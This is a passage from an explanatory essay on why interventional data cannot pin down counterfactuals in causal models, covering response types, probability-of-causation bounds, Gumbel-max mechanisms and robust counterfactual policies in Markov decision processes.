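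An agent can sometimes do best by leaving a variable alone. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, an agent can set two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, and can observe a fair coin C. The reward is 1 if C = 1 or if X₂ matches another coin that the agent cannot see, and 0 otherwise. If the agent leaves X₂ alone, X₂ matches the hidden coin whenever X₁ equals C, which happens 80% of the time if the agent also leaves X₁ alone.

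An agent that sets both variables can only guess the hidden coin, so it earns 0.75 on average. If it sets X₁ equal to C and leaves X₂ alone, it earns 1 every time. Even doing nothing earns it 0.9. The mechanism for X₂ depends on information the agent lacks, and the agent loses the benefit of that information when it takes control of X₂. The example also depends on hidden common causes, which Lee and Bareinboim allow and the SCIM definition rules out. The 2026 text of *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to an agent that learns while using different scopes in different episodes.

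Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, modify the SCIM for use in economics. They add constraints on decisions, such as that a consumer cannot spend more than they have. They also allow "root" variables that have neither a function nor a probability distribution, so that one model's output can be used as another's input. For example, the result of a model of how much to save can be used in a model of how to invest the savings.

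A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time. It adds a discount variable, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and a rule that feeds the values at the end of one period into the roots of the next. In one example, a consumer's income has a lasting part and a temporary part, but the consumer sees only their combined effect on the money available. The consumer decides how much to spend and how accurately to remember the past, and more accurate memory carries a larger penalty.

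Benthall and Lujan argue that these processes can express more than partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard models of acting over time with incomplete information. Their argument relies on the usual way of analysing those models, which gives the agent a running summary of everything it has observed. In their framework, the agent has memory only if the modeller adds it to the graph.

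The three steps still work in this setting once we specify the policy and a distribution over each root's values. Without a distribution for a root, there is nothing to update, so a counterfactual that depends on that root has no probability.

### Are probabilities enough?

The calculations above used only ordinary probability. We listed the possible background values, discarded those that conflicted with the evidence, and added up what was left. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that causal questions in general can be answered with one joint probability model covering both the actual situation and the hypothetical one. They are responding to Pearl, who has maintained that such questions need a language richer than that of statistics. They accept that Pearl's notation is useful but deny that it is necessary.

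In their example, a friend took some aspirin before an exam and still had a headache for hours, and the question is whether a larger dose would have cured it in time. They build a model with two copies of the dose and of the headache's duration, but only one of its initial severity, which has to be the same in the actual and counterfactual cases. Conditioning on what happened to the friend gives a distribution for the duration under the larger dose. They note that this is closely related to the twin network that Pearl developed with Alexander Balke.

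By convention, the actual and hypothetical cases in an SCM share every background variable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' approach makes this choice explicit, and they think it is sometimes wrong. If the unexplained part of a headache's duration reflects the friend's age and weight, both cases should share it. But if it comes from small variations in how much of the drug each tablet contains, there is little reason to expect the same variation in a different dose.

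The same choice arises for the recommender. We took E to be a trait of the user, and found that if a user's opinions had not shifted, they would have shifted with probability 0.25 after political posts. If E instead described which political post was shown, and we drew a new post for the hypothetical case, the probability would be 0.4.

Redrawing the noise causes a problem even when the friend's hypothetical dose is exactly the dose they took. In an SCM, the headache then lasts exactly as long as it actually did. With fresh noise it may last longer or shorter, so the calculation seems to be about another headache of equal severity rather than this one. The problem would be worse for incentives, because a policy counts as responding to a variable if its decision changes in even a single case. If the agent tossed its private coin again for the hypothetical case, any policy that used the coin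 would appear to respond to everything.

So the argument is right about notation, and an SCM is one kind of probability model. But the argument does not remove the need for assumptions that go beyond the data, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues show in an appendix by altering their own example.

Suppose a headache of known severity typically lasts two hours divided by the number of tablets taken, so half a tablet gives four hours and two tablets give one hour. The actual duration is the typical one multiplied by a random factor, which is as likely to double it as to halve it. The friend took half a tablet and had a headache for eight hours, twice the typical length. If the same factor applies at every dose, the headache would have lasted two hours with two tablets, which is also twice the typical length.

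If we change the model so that the factor works in reverse for doses below one tablet, someone who does worse than usual on a small dose would do correspondingly better than usual on a large one. Because doubling and halving are equally likely, the distribution of durations at each dose stays the same, and so does everything in the survey data. But under the changed model, two tablets would have cut the friend's headache to half an hour.

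A Bayesian can still answer by assigning a probability to each model and averaging the results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that some uncertainty may remain even with unlimited data. Here all of it would remain, because both models predict every survey equally well. Someone who starts out thinking the two models equally likely will still think so after surveying a million headaches.

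## Why models that agree on every intervention can disagree on counterfactuals

The two headache models fitted every survey equally well but gave different answers about what a larger dose would have done for the friend. The sprinkler example has the same problem. Its variables have only two values each, so we can write down every model that fits the data and see how much their answers differ.

### Four kinds of season

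In any one season, the grass either would or would not be healthy with the sprinkler on, and either would or would not be healthy with it off. This gives four response types:

| Response type | Healthy with sprinkler off? | Healthy with sprinkler on? | Share of seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always healthy | Yes | Yes | a |
| Healthy only if sprinkled | No | Yes | 0.9 − a |
| Healthy only if not sprinkled | Yes | No | 0.1 − a |
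| Never healthy | No | No | a |

The third type might be a season with waterlogged soil.

To get the last column, let a be the share of seasons in which the grass is always healthy. With the sprinkler on, the grass is healthy in the first two types of season. Their shares must add up to 0.9, so the second is 0.9 − a. With the sprinkler off, it is healthy in the first and third types, which must add up to 0.1, so the third share is 0.1 − a. That leaves 1 − a − (0.9 − a) − (0.1 − a) = a for the seasons in which the grass is never healthy. Shares can't be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.1, and every value in that range fits the data. (The derivation relies on independent background variables: the mix of response types has to be the same whether or not the sprinkler happens to be on.)

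No experiment can reveal a, because different values of a can produce the same rates of healthy grass with the sprinkler on and off. If the grass is healthy in one season and unhealthy in another regardless of the sprinkler, we can swap the two seasons' outcomes with the sprinkler off. The grass is then healthy only if sprinkled in the first season, and only if not sprinkled in the second. The outcomes with the sprinkler on are unchanged, and with it off there is still one healthy lawn and one unhealthy one. Enough of these swaps will reduce a from 0.1 to 0.

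The counterfactuals do change. Suppose we see healthy grass and don't know whether the sprinkler was on. How likely is it that the grass would have been healthy with the sprinkler off? Half of all seasons have healthy grass. In 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of all seasons the sprinkler is off and the grass is healthy, so the answer for those is plainly yes. In another 0.5 × a, the sprinkler is on but the grass would have done well anyway. Therefore

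P(H_{S=0} = 1 | H = 1) = (0.05 + 0.5a) / 0.5 = 0.1 + a.

If we also know that the sprinkler was on, the answer is a / 0.9, the always-healthy share of the seasons in which sprinkled grass is healthy. Here are both answers for three values of a:

| | a = 0 | a = 0.09 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy with the sprinkler on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Healthy with the sprinkler off | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
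| Grass is healthy; would have been with the sprinkler off | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Sprinkler was on and grass is healthy; would have been with it off | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Share of seasons in which sprinkling harms the grass | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last row is 0.1 − a, the share of seasons in which the grass is healthy only if not sprinkled. This is a cross-world quantity because it depends on what would happen to the same grass both with the sprinkler on and with it off. Sprinkling raises the rate of healthy grass by 0.8 in every column, but it ruins the grass in one season out of ten when a is 0 and never does when a is 0.1.

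Carey makes the same point with two models of the lawn. In the first, the grass is healthy only if sprinkled in 90% of seasons and healthy only if not sprinkled in the other 10%, so a = 0. In the second, sprinkling never does harm. The thesis gives the second model's probabilities as 0.05 for always healthy, 0.9 for healthy only if sprinkled and 0.05 for never healthy. These must be a slip, because they would make sprinkled grass healthy 95% of the time rather than 90%, and a simple trial could then tell the two models apart. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 instead, the models agree on every intervention, and the second has a = 0.1.

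### Why four types are enough

A real lawn depends on soil, temperature, pests and much else, so the background variable for H might have millions of possible values. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, first presented in 1994) shows that we can ignore nearly all of this detail. Each background value makes H a function of S, and there are only four functions from a two-valued cause to a two-valued effect, so we can sort the background values into four groups by the function they produce. Two values in the same group give the same grass under every setting of the sprinkler, so which of them occurred cannot affect the answer to any question about H under different settings of S. The family with parameter a therefore covers every model of the lawn with independent background variables, however complicated its mechanism.

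Balke and Pearl call the variable that records the group a response-function variable. Their example has the same numbers as the lawn example. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Neither went to tonight's party, and Balke and Pearl ask whether Bob would have gone if Ann had.

Suppose the only reason Bob ever misses a party that Ann attends is that he is sometimes angry with her, and when he is angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. Ann stayed away tonight, so if Bob were angry he would have gone. He didn't go, so he isn't angry, and he would certainly have gone if Ann had. If he instead misses those parties because he is ill or has a paper to finish, Balke and Pearl put the probability that he would have gone if she had at 90%.

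In terms of the response types, the answer is (0.9 − a) / 0.9. The angry Bob corresponds to a = 0. An answer of exactly 90% requires a = 0.09, which means that what Bob would do if Ann went is statistically independent of what he would do if she didn't. A Bob who is too ill to go out doesn't quite meet this condition, because he would stay at home whatever Ann did, which makes a equal to 0.1 and the answer about 89%.

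The philosopher Sander Beckers thinks this independence is sometimes the right assumption. Pearl's approach assumes that we can always add background variables until every outcome is determined, and Dawid has long objected that such variables may correspond to nothing real. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers sides with Dawid and argues that even simple systems can have probabilities that no realistic extra variable would explain. He doesn't conclude that counterfactuals about these systems are meaningless. He argues that if a model includes every cause, the potential responses to different settings must be independent of one another.

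For the lawn, that would give a = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But the rule applies only if nothing else affects the grass, and damp soil does, so a is still unknown for an ordinary lawn. Beckers expects to find complete models mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

### A fair coin that may or may not depend on its cause

The lawn's counterfactuals vary only a little because its rates, 0.9 and 0.1, are close to 1 and 0. The variation can be much larger. Let X and Y be binary, with an arrow from X to Y, and suppose Y is 1 with probability 1/2 whichever way we set X.

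Suppose that before each trial, a hidden mechanism either connects a switch to a light or leaves them unconnected. If they are connected, a coin toss determines whether "up" means on or off. If they aren't, a coin toss determines whether the light stays on or off throughout the trial. An experimenter who sets the switch at random sees the light on half the time in either position, whether the switch is always connected or never connected.

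Let q be the share of cases in which Y follows X. The share in which Y does the opposite must also be q, since otherwise Y would be 1 more often under one setting than under the other. In the remaining 1 − 2q of cases Y ignores X, and half of these have Y = 1 throughout. So q can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| Response type | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows X | 0 | 1 | q |
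| Does the opposite of X | 1 | 0 | q |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 − q |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 − q |

No intervention reveals q. Setting X gives a fair coin for every value of q, and setting Y leaves X as it was.

Bareinboim and colleagues use the two extremes of this family to describe a treatment (X) and a patient's survival (Y). In a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. Suppose one patient took the treatment and died. This patient must belong either to the type whose Y is the opposite of X or to the type whose Y is always 0, so the probability that the patient would have survived without the treatment is q / 0.5 = 2q. If q = 0, the treatment made no difference to this patient, and if q = 0.5, it caused the death. The trial results are compatible with both answers and with every probability in between.

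Such a trial does not show that the treatment does nothing. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical educational programme whose average effect is about zero. A school might scrap the programme, even though it helped a sizeable group of students and harmed another. The value of q also affects which incentives an agent has, as later sections explain.

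### The argument for any graph

Both families have one cause and one effect. The same thing happens in larger models, and the proof for independent background variables is short.

Suppose each variable Vᵢ has a function fᵢ of its parents and its own background variable Eᵢ. Its conditional probability table is then

P(vᵢ | paᵢ) = P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Eᵢ) = vᵢ).

Now set some variables X to x, and ask how likely the whole model is to produce a particular list of values v that agrees with x. It produces v exactly when fᵢ(paᵢ, Eᵢ) = vᵢ for every variable outside X, with the parents' values paᵢ taken from v. We can check this by working through the variables in the order of the arrows, because each variable gets the right value if its parents already have theirs. Each of these conditions involves a different background variable, and the background variables are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities:

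P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over the variables outside X.

This is the product formula for causal Bayesian networks, and the functions affect it only through the tables. Two models with the same graph and the same tables therefore agree on every intervention, including interventions on several variables at once. A policy only adds one more table to the product, so observing an agent under every possible policy and every intervention on the other variables would not distinguish the models.

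Many different functions can produce the same table, because the table does not determine how the outcomes under different settings of the parents are related within a single case. We can make them independent, or swap outcomes between cases as we did for the lawn, without changing any row. The only exception is a table with no more than one uncertain row. For example, if the grass were never healthy without the sprinkler, swapping outcomes between cases would change nothing.

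The number of quantities that interventions leave undetermined grows quickly with the number of causes. For the lawn, three numbers are needed to fix the shares of the response types, and the table supplies two, leaving a undetermined. With two binary causes there are sixteen response types, so fifteen numbers are needed, and the corresponding table supplies only four.

### What "almost always" means in the causal hierarchy theorem

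The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues covers a wider class of models: all SCMs without cycles over a fixed, finite set of variables, each with finitely many values. Background variables may be shared or dependent. Two models agree at a level of the hierarchy if exactly the same statements at that level are true in both. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. By the theorem, the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

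"Measure" here means volume. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree on every counterfactual as a single model, and describe each one by a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The models fill a region of a high-dimensional space, and those with a collapse have zero volume in it.

With a randomised sprinkler we can draw the picture. A model is four shares that add up to 1, which is a point in a tetrahedron with one pure response type at each corner. An experiment measures two rates, and the models that fit them lie along a straight line through the tetrahedron. For the lawn, that line is the family in a. It shrinks to a single point only if one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1, and the models with such a rate lie on four of the tetrahedron's six edges. An edge has no volume. (The fair-coin family runs between the midpoints of the other two edges.)

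Experimental facts determine all the counterfactual ones only in exceptional models, and observations alone never determine all the experimental facts. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, patients take a treatment exactly when two hidden fair coins match. Without intervention, they survive exactly when the first coin is 1, so treatment and survival are independent in the records. A treated patient would also survive if the first coin were 0 and the second 1, but patients with this combination go untreated because their coins don't match. If a doctor treats everyone, the quarter of patients with this combination also survive, and the survival rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

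To show that models can agree on every experiment but disagree on counterfactuals, the proof generalizes the swap from the lawn example. It takes two background settings in which some variable would respond differently and swaps the two responses with a small probability.

Models with a collapse exist even though they have measure zero. If there is good reason to think a mechanism is deterministic, the fact that deterministic mechanisms have measure zero need not change that judgment. The theorem also doesn't settle the matter for SCIMs. They have independent background variables, and models with that property have measure zero among all SCMs, so a statement about almost all SCMs could in principle have failed for every SCIM. The argument from tables in the previous section covers them.

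### Why experiments cannot confirm the exceptions

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that experiments can't tell us whether we are dealing with one of the exceptional models. Ibeling and Icard also co-authored the original theorem, and their 2021 version of the theorem replaces volume with a notion of closeness.

The theorem is about models with binary variables, possibly infinitely many of them. Each model's results in all possible experiments form a single point, and two points are close, roughly speaking, if their probabilities are close (the weak topology). A set of points is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that contains no point of the set, and *meager* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. The theorem is that the points whose experimental results determine every counterfactual form a meager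 set.

Meager sets matter because statistical tests cannot verify any part of them. Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, for larger and larger samples, whose probability of accepting the hypothesis never exceeds some fixed bound when it is false and approaches 1 when it is true. Even if the experimenter gets a sample from every conceivable experiment at every step, a hypothesis is verifiable only if it is open, meaning that whenever it holds for some set of results it also holds for all sufficiently close ones. No part of a meager set meets this condition, because a meager set contains no open region.

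Experiments can verify that grass does better with the sprinkler than without, because if this is true, it stays true when the probabilities shift very slightly. If sprinkled grass were always healthy, experiments would determine every counterfactual about the lawn, but they can't verify that it is. One dead lawn would refute the claim, but a thousand healthy ones can't rule out a success rate of 99.999%.

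The problem remains even if we know the order in which the variables occur. Ibeling and Icard prove the result using familiar counterfactual quantities, such as the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment and not without it. For the lawn, this is the share of seasons in which the grass is healthy only if sprinkled. Ibeling and Icard conclude that experiments can't verify any assumption that lets us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from experiments.

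This is a limit on what we can learn by sampling outcomes. Someone who can take a machine apart or read its program may have other grounds for believing it is deterministic.

We may also need only a few counterfactuals. A counterfactual quantity is identifiable if all the SCMs that satisfy our assumptions and fit our data give it the same value, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) defines the identifiability of the whole counterfactual level in a similar way. Assuming that water never harms grass makes the lawn's counterfactuals identifiable, because it sets a to 0.1. But the model predicts the same experimental results for every value of a, so no trial on this lawn could test the assumption.

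## Bounds and assumptions that narrow the possible answers

We can use a trial to narrow down the share of seasons in which the grass is healthy only if sprinkled, but not to find it exactly. That share is 0.9 − a, and a lies between 0 and 0.1, so the share lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Statisticians call it partial identification when they accept a range instead of assuming enough to get a single number.

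We can find the same range without listing response types. The grass would be healthy with the sprinkler on in 90% of seasons, and unhealthy with it off in 90%. Both things can't be true in more than 90% of seasons. Each fails in 10%, so at least one fails in at most 20%, which leaves at least 80% in which both are true. In general, if an outcome has probability p₁ with a treatment and p₀ without it, the share of cases in which it occurs only with the treatment satisfies

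max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that some model that fits the trial reaches each end. Only more data or another assumption could narrow them.

### What records add to a trial

Tian and Pearl (2013, first presented in 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, bound three related quantities, which have these values for the lawn:

| Quantity | Question | Range |
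|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | In what share of seasons is the grass healthy only if sprinkled? | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | The sprinkler was on and the grass is healthy. Would it have been unhealthy with the sprinkler off? | 0.89 to 1 |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | The sprinkler was off and the grass is unhealthy. Would it have been healthy with the sprinkler on? | 0.89 to 1 |

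Their bounds also cover treatments that people choose for themselves, where the records may differ from a trial. People who choose the treatment may have a different mix of the four response types from people who don't, so there are eight unknown shares. The trial and the records each fix some sums of these shares. Linear programming then finds the largest and smallest values of the quantity that are consistent with those sums.

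Let X be the treatment and Y the outcome, with p₁ and p₀ from the trial and the other probabilities from the records. The bounds on PNS are

max{0, p₁ − p₀, P(Y=1) − p₀, p₁ − P(Y=1)} ≤ PNS ≤ min{p₁, 1 − p₀, P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0), p₁ − p₀ + P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1)}.

For PN they are

[P(Y=1) − p₀] / P(X=1, Y=1) ≤ PN ≤ [1 − p₀ − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1),

with 0 in place of a negative lower bound and 1 in place of an upper bound above 1.

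Tian and Pearl apply these bounds to an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a painkiller. Half of the people in the records took it.

| Deaths per 1,000 people | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records | 2 | 28 |

The trial and the records together show that the drug certainly killed the man, although the trial alone seems to favour the manufacturer because the drug adds only two deaths per thousand. The trial also shows that 14 people per thousand in the whole population would die without the drug. In the records, non-users who died make up 14 per thousand of the whole population. They account for everyone who would die without the drug, so no user would have died without it. The lower bound on PN is therefore (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

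The conclusion is definite, but a small change in the data would weaken it. If 14.5 untreated people per thousand had died in the trial, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0.5. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers and ignored sampling error.

Another example is a man who survived without the drug and is now deciding whether to take it. The risk of death from taking it is 0.2% according to the records and 1.6% according to the trial, but neither figure is specific to people who declined the drug and survived. For them, the bounds on PS put the risk between 0.2% and 3.1%. To use this range for a new decision, we have to assume that the man's susceptibility hasn't changed since he declined the drug.

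Records narrow the range only when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Nothing does in the lawn example, so the records show the same rates as the trial, and the range stays at 0.8 to 0.9. When such an influence exists, the bounds hold even if nobody has measured it.

Extending these formulas beyond two-valued variables took much longer. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values. Shu and Li proved that these formulas are sharp in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026).

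### Searching every compatible model

A larger graph may have no ready-made formula for bounds. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2022) extend response types to any causal graph whose observed variables are discrete in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*. They prove that any model of such a graph, however complicated its background variables, has the same counterfactual probabilities as some model with the same graph and finitely many background values.

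We can therefore treat the probabilities of those background values as unknowns and write each fact from the data as an equation in them. We then minimise and maximise the counterfactual we care about, subject to these equations, to get its sharp bounds. For the lawn there are four unknowns, and the bounds are 0.8 and 0.9. In larger graphs the expressions are often polynomials, because we multiply the probabilities of independent background variables.

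The large number of unknowns makes this difficult. If the next state of a process depends on which of ten states it is in and which of two actions the agent takes, there are 20 settings of the causes and 10²⁰ response types. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide an approximate method that uses random sampling.

Ruling out impossible events sometimes makes an exact search for the bounds feasible. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) ask whether a woman who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had not refused to pay for scans. Their model has seven possible health states, which a scan reveals only imperfectly. In general, a model of this size has more than 10⁴¹ unknowns, but most of these concern impossible events, such as death directly from an undiagnosed early-stage cancer. Removing them leaves 16,124 unknowns, few enough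 for an optimiser to find the bounds within hours.

Bounds may still be too wide to be useful. Adding an assumption can narrow them, but Maringgele cites a warning from the economist Charles Manski that the more we narrow an estimate by assumption, the more we risk getting an answer that is precise but wrong.

### Monotonicity

An outcome is monotonic in a treatment if the treatment never changes it in the unwanted direction. For the lawn, this means assuming that water never harms the grass, which sets a to 0.1 and therefore PNS to 0.8. Whenever monotonicity holds, PNS equals p₁ − p₀ and PN equals its lower bound.

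Waterlogged soil would make the assumption false for the lawn. Data can sometimes reveal that the assumption is false. Tian and Pearl show that under monotonicity the overall rate of the outcome in the records must lie between the two trial rates. In the lawsuit, monotonicity means that the drug never prevents a death. The overall death rate is 0.015, between 0.014 and 0.016, so the data are consistent with the assumption. A rate outside that range would have meant either that the assumption was false or that the trial and the records came from different populations.

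But passing the test is weak evidence, because the same numbers also fit a drug that would kill 1.6% of people and save another 1.4%. The test is useless for the lawn, because the overall rate there is an average of the two trial rates and therefore always lies between them.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max mechanism

Monotonicity needs an order from worse to better, which many outcomes lack. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four unordered outcomes:

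| Outcome | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred, and we want to know what would have happened under the alternative. Suppose also that the mechanism draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns each outcome an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, which under the alternative gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range gives outcome 4. The answer therefore depends on the order, which no experiment can reveal.

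Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 an odd answer because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Their condition of *counterfactual stability* excludes it. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the alternative multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i. Here that leaves outcomes 2 and 4. When the treatment and the outcome each have two possible values, stability implies monotonicity.

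But stability doesn't determine how likely outcomes 2 and 4 are. In this example, it allows any probability from 0 to 1 that outcome 2 would have occurred again. To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag choose one mechanism that satisfies stability, the Gumbel-max mechanism. It draws an independent random score for each outcome, adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability, and selects the outcome with the highest total. Each score is −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1, so that each outcome is selected with its own probability.

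To compute a counterfactual, we keep only the sets of scores that would have produced the actual outcome, replace the old probabilities with the new ones, and see which outcome wins. In the example, outcome 2 wins again with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 wins with probability 0.23.

Haugh and Singal show that stability can allow outcomes that background knowledge rules out. In their example, patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If doctors know that treatment never makes anyone worse, a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment could not have had a bad one with it. Stability still allows the bad outcome, because the probability of "bad" stays the same while that of "better" falls. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives that outcome a probability of about 6%.

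No data could reveal this error, since the Gumbel-max mechanism can reproduce any table of probabilities. For the same reason, experiments can never refute stability in a model with independent background variables. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this, and they left open whether other mechanisms that can reproduce any table also satisfy stability. Haugh and Singal found that some do, so even someone who accepts stability needs a further reason to choose Gumbel-max.

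The mechanism can still be useful for finding mistakes in a learned policy. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, then trained a treatment policy on records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. The policy was worse than the simulated doctors, but standard evaluation methods rated it better, and averaging over counterfactual histories gave an equally optimistic estimate. However, they were able to use the counterfactuals to identify the 10% of patients who had died but supposedly would have lived under the new policy. One of these patients' charts showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

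### Invertible mechanisms

Continuous outcomes allow a different assumption, that the background variable is a single number and a higher number always means taller grass, with or without the sprinkler. Each lawn then keeps its rank whether or not it is watered. Suppose grass heights are spread evenly between 2 and 6 cm without the sprinkler, and between 4 and 12 cm with it. An unsprinkled lawn that has grown to 3 cm is a quarter of the way up its range, so with the sprinkler it would also have been a quarter of the way up, at 6 cm.

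*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves the general result that counterfactuals are identifiable for a one-dimensional outcome with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution, if its mechanism is also smooth and strictly increasing in the background variable at every setting of the causes. The proof assumes no hidden common cause. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) gives conditions under which an instrument makes counterfactuals identifiable even with a hidden common cause. An instrument is a variable that shifts the cause but is independent of the outcome's background variable.

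Such a mechanism is invertible, meaning that we can work out the background value from the causes and the outcome. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) shows that if every mechanism in a model is invertible, we can recover all the background values from a complete observation. This removes the uncertainty about the case but not about the functions. If the lawns that do worst when dry do best when watered, the mechanism is still invertible, but the 3 cm lawn would have grown to 10 cm. Trials would show the same two ranges of heights either way.

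Lawns could change rank if they differ in more than one way. Sandy soil might hurt a lawn only in dry conditions, while shade limits its growth however much water it gets. A trial can show whether heights vary continuously, but not whether a given lawn would keep its rank. The assumption also fails for an outcome such as whether the grass is healthy, because many background values lead to the same result.

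### Optimising against every compatible model

Counterfactual answers are harder to narrow down when an agent acts repeatedly, because uncertainty about each step carries over to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated action as a series of steps in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. A counterfactual question in an MDP might be which treatment plan would have saved a particular patient, given everything that happened to them.

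Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, apply Zhang and colleagues' search to this setting and prove that it reduces to short formulas. If a transition with probability p occurred, and the transition we are asking about has ordinary probability r, then without further assumptions its counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (r + p − 1) / p) and min(1, r / p).

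For a healthy sprinkled lawn, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, so the probability that it would have been healthy without the sprinkler is between 0 and 0.11, the same range we got from the response types.

To narrow the bounds, Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Monotonicity requires that the observed outcome never becomes less likely in the counterfactual, and that outcomes that were possible but did not occur never become more likely. In their example, a process moved from state 0 to state 1 when it could have gone to any of three states. They ask where it would have gone if it had started in state 1, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Without assumptions, the bounds on both probabilities are 0 to 1. Gumbel-max raises the probability of state 2 to 0.65. Under counterfactual monotonicity, neither probability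 can rise, and since they must add up to 1, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

This amounts to assuming that the observation is uninformative here. The assumptions usually have a smaller effect. They reduce the average width of the bounds from 0.65 to 0.55 in the least predictable test environment and hardly change it in a sepsis simulator. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that similar constraints can often give much tighter bounds.

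Lally and colleagues then choose the policy with the best worst-case reward across all the remaining models. In the sepsis simulator, this robust policy's worst-case value averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on Gumbel-max. The robust policy was bound to do better on this measure because it was chosen to maximise it, so only the size of the gap is informative. In some simulations, the Gumbel-max policy had the higher average reward.

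This method assumes we know the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) drops that assumption. It estimates a confidence interval for each transition probability, then bounds the counterfactuals over every process within those intervals and every causal model compatible with each process. For example, if a small trial put the lawn's rates at 0.85 to 0.95 with the sprinkler and 0.05 to 0.15 without it, the upper bound would rise from 0.11 to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18. If the intervals contain the true process with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

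The bounds make it possible to find the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward in the worst case. In one run of GridWorld, a navigation task, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed.

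The tests covered two versions of GridWorld, another navigation task called Frozen Lake, an aircraft task and the sepsis simulator. This table shows the average reward of three policies in the worst compatible causal model. It leaves out sepsis, where the Gumbel-max calculation was too slow to run.

| Environment | Robust policy, true probabilities | Robust policy, 100,000 simulated paths | Gumbel-max policy, 100,000 simulated paths |
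|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Learning the probabilities from data therefore reduced the robust policy's performance only slightly in these environments. A separate test in the more predictable GridWorld shows how much more data can reduce the uncertainty. For each of 100 observed runs, Lally and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the reward that a better policy would have earned. These bounds averaged 183 and 398 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 paths, 241 and 389 with a million paths, and 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities. An experiment could directly measure the policy's average reward over all runs, which is 333, but even unlimited data would leave a wide range for what it would have earned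 in a typical individual run.

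## From value of information to response incentives: where counterfactuals enter

In a later post of *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who looks at a weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. He also notices whether his newspaper has arrived. He can work out what the forecast is worth to him without answering any counterfactual questions.

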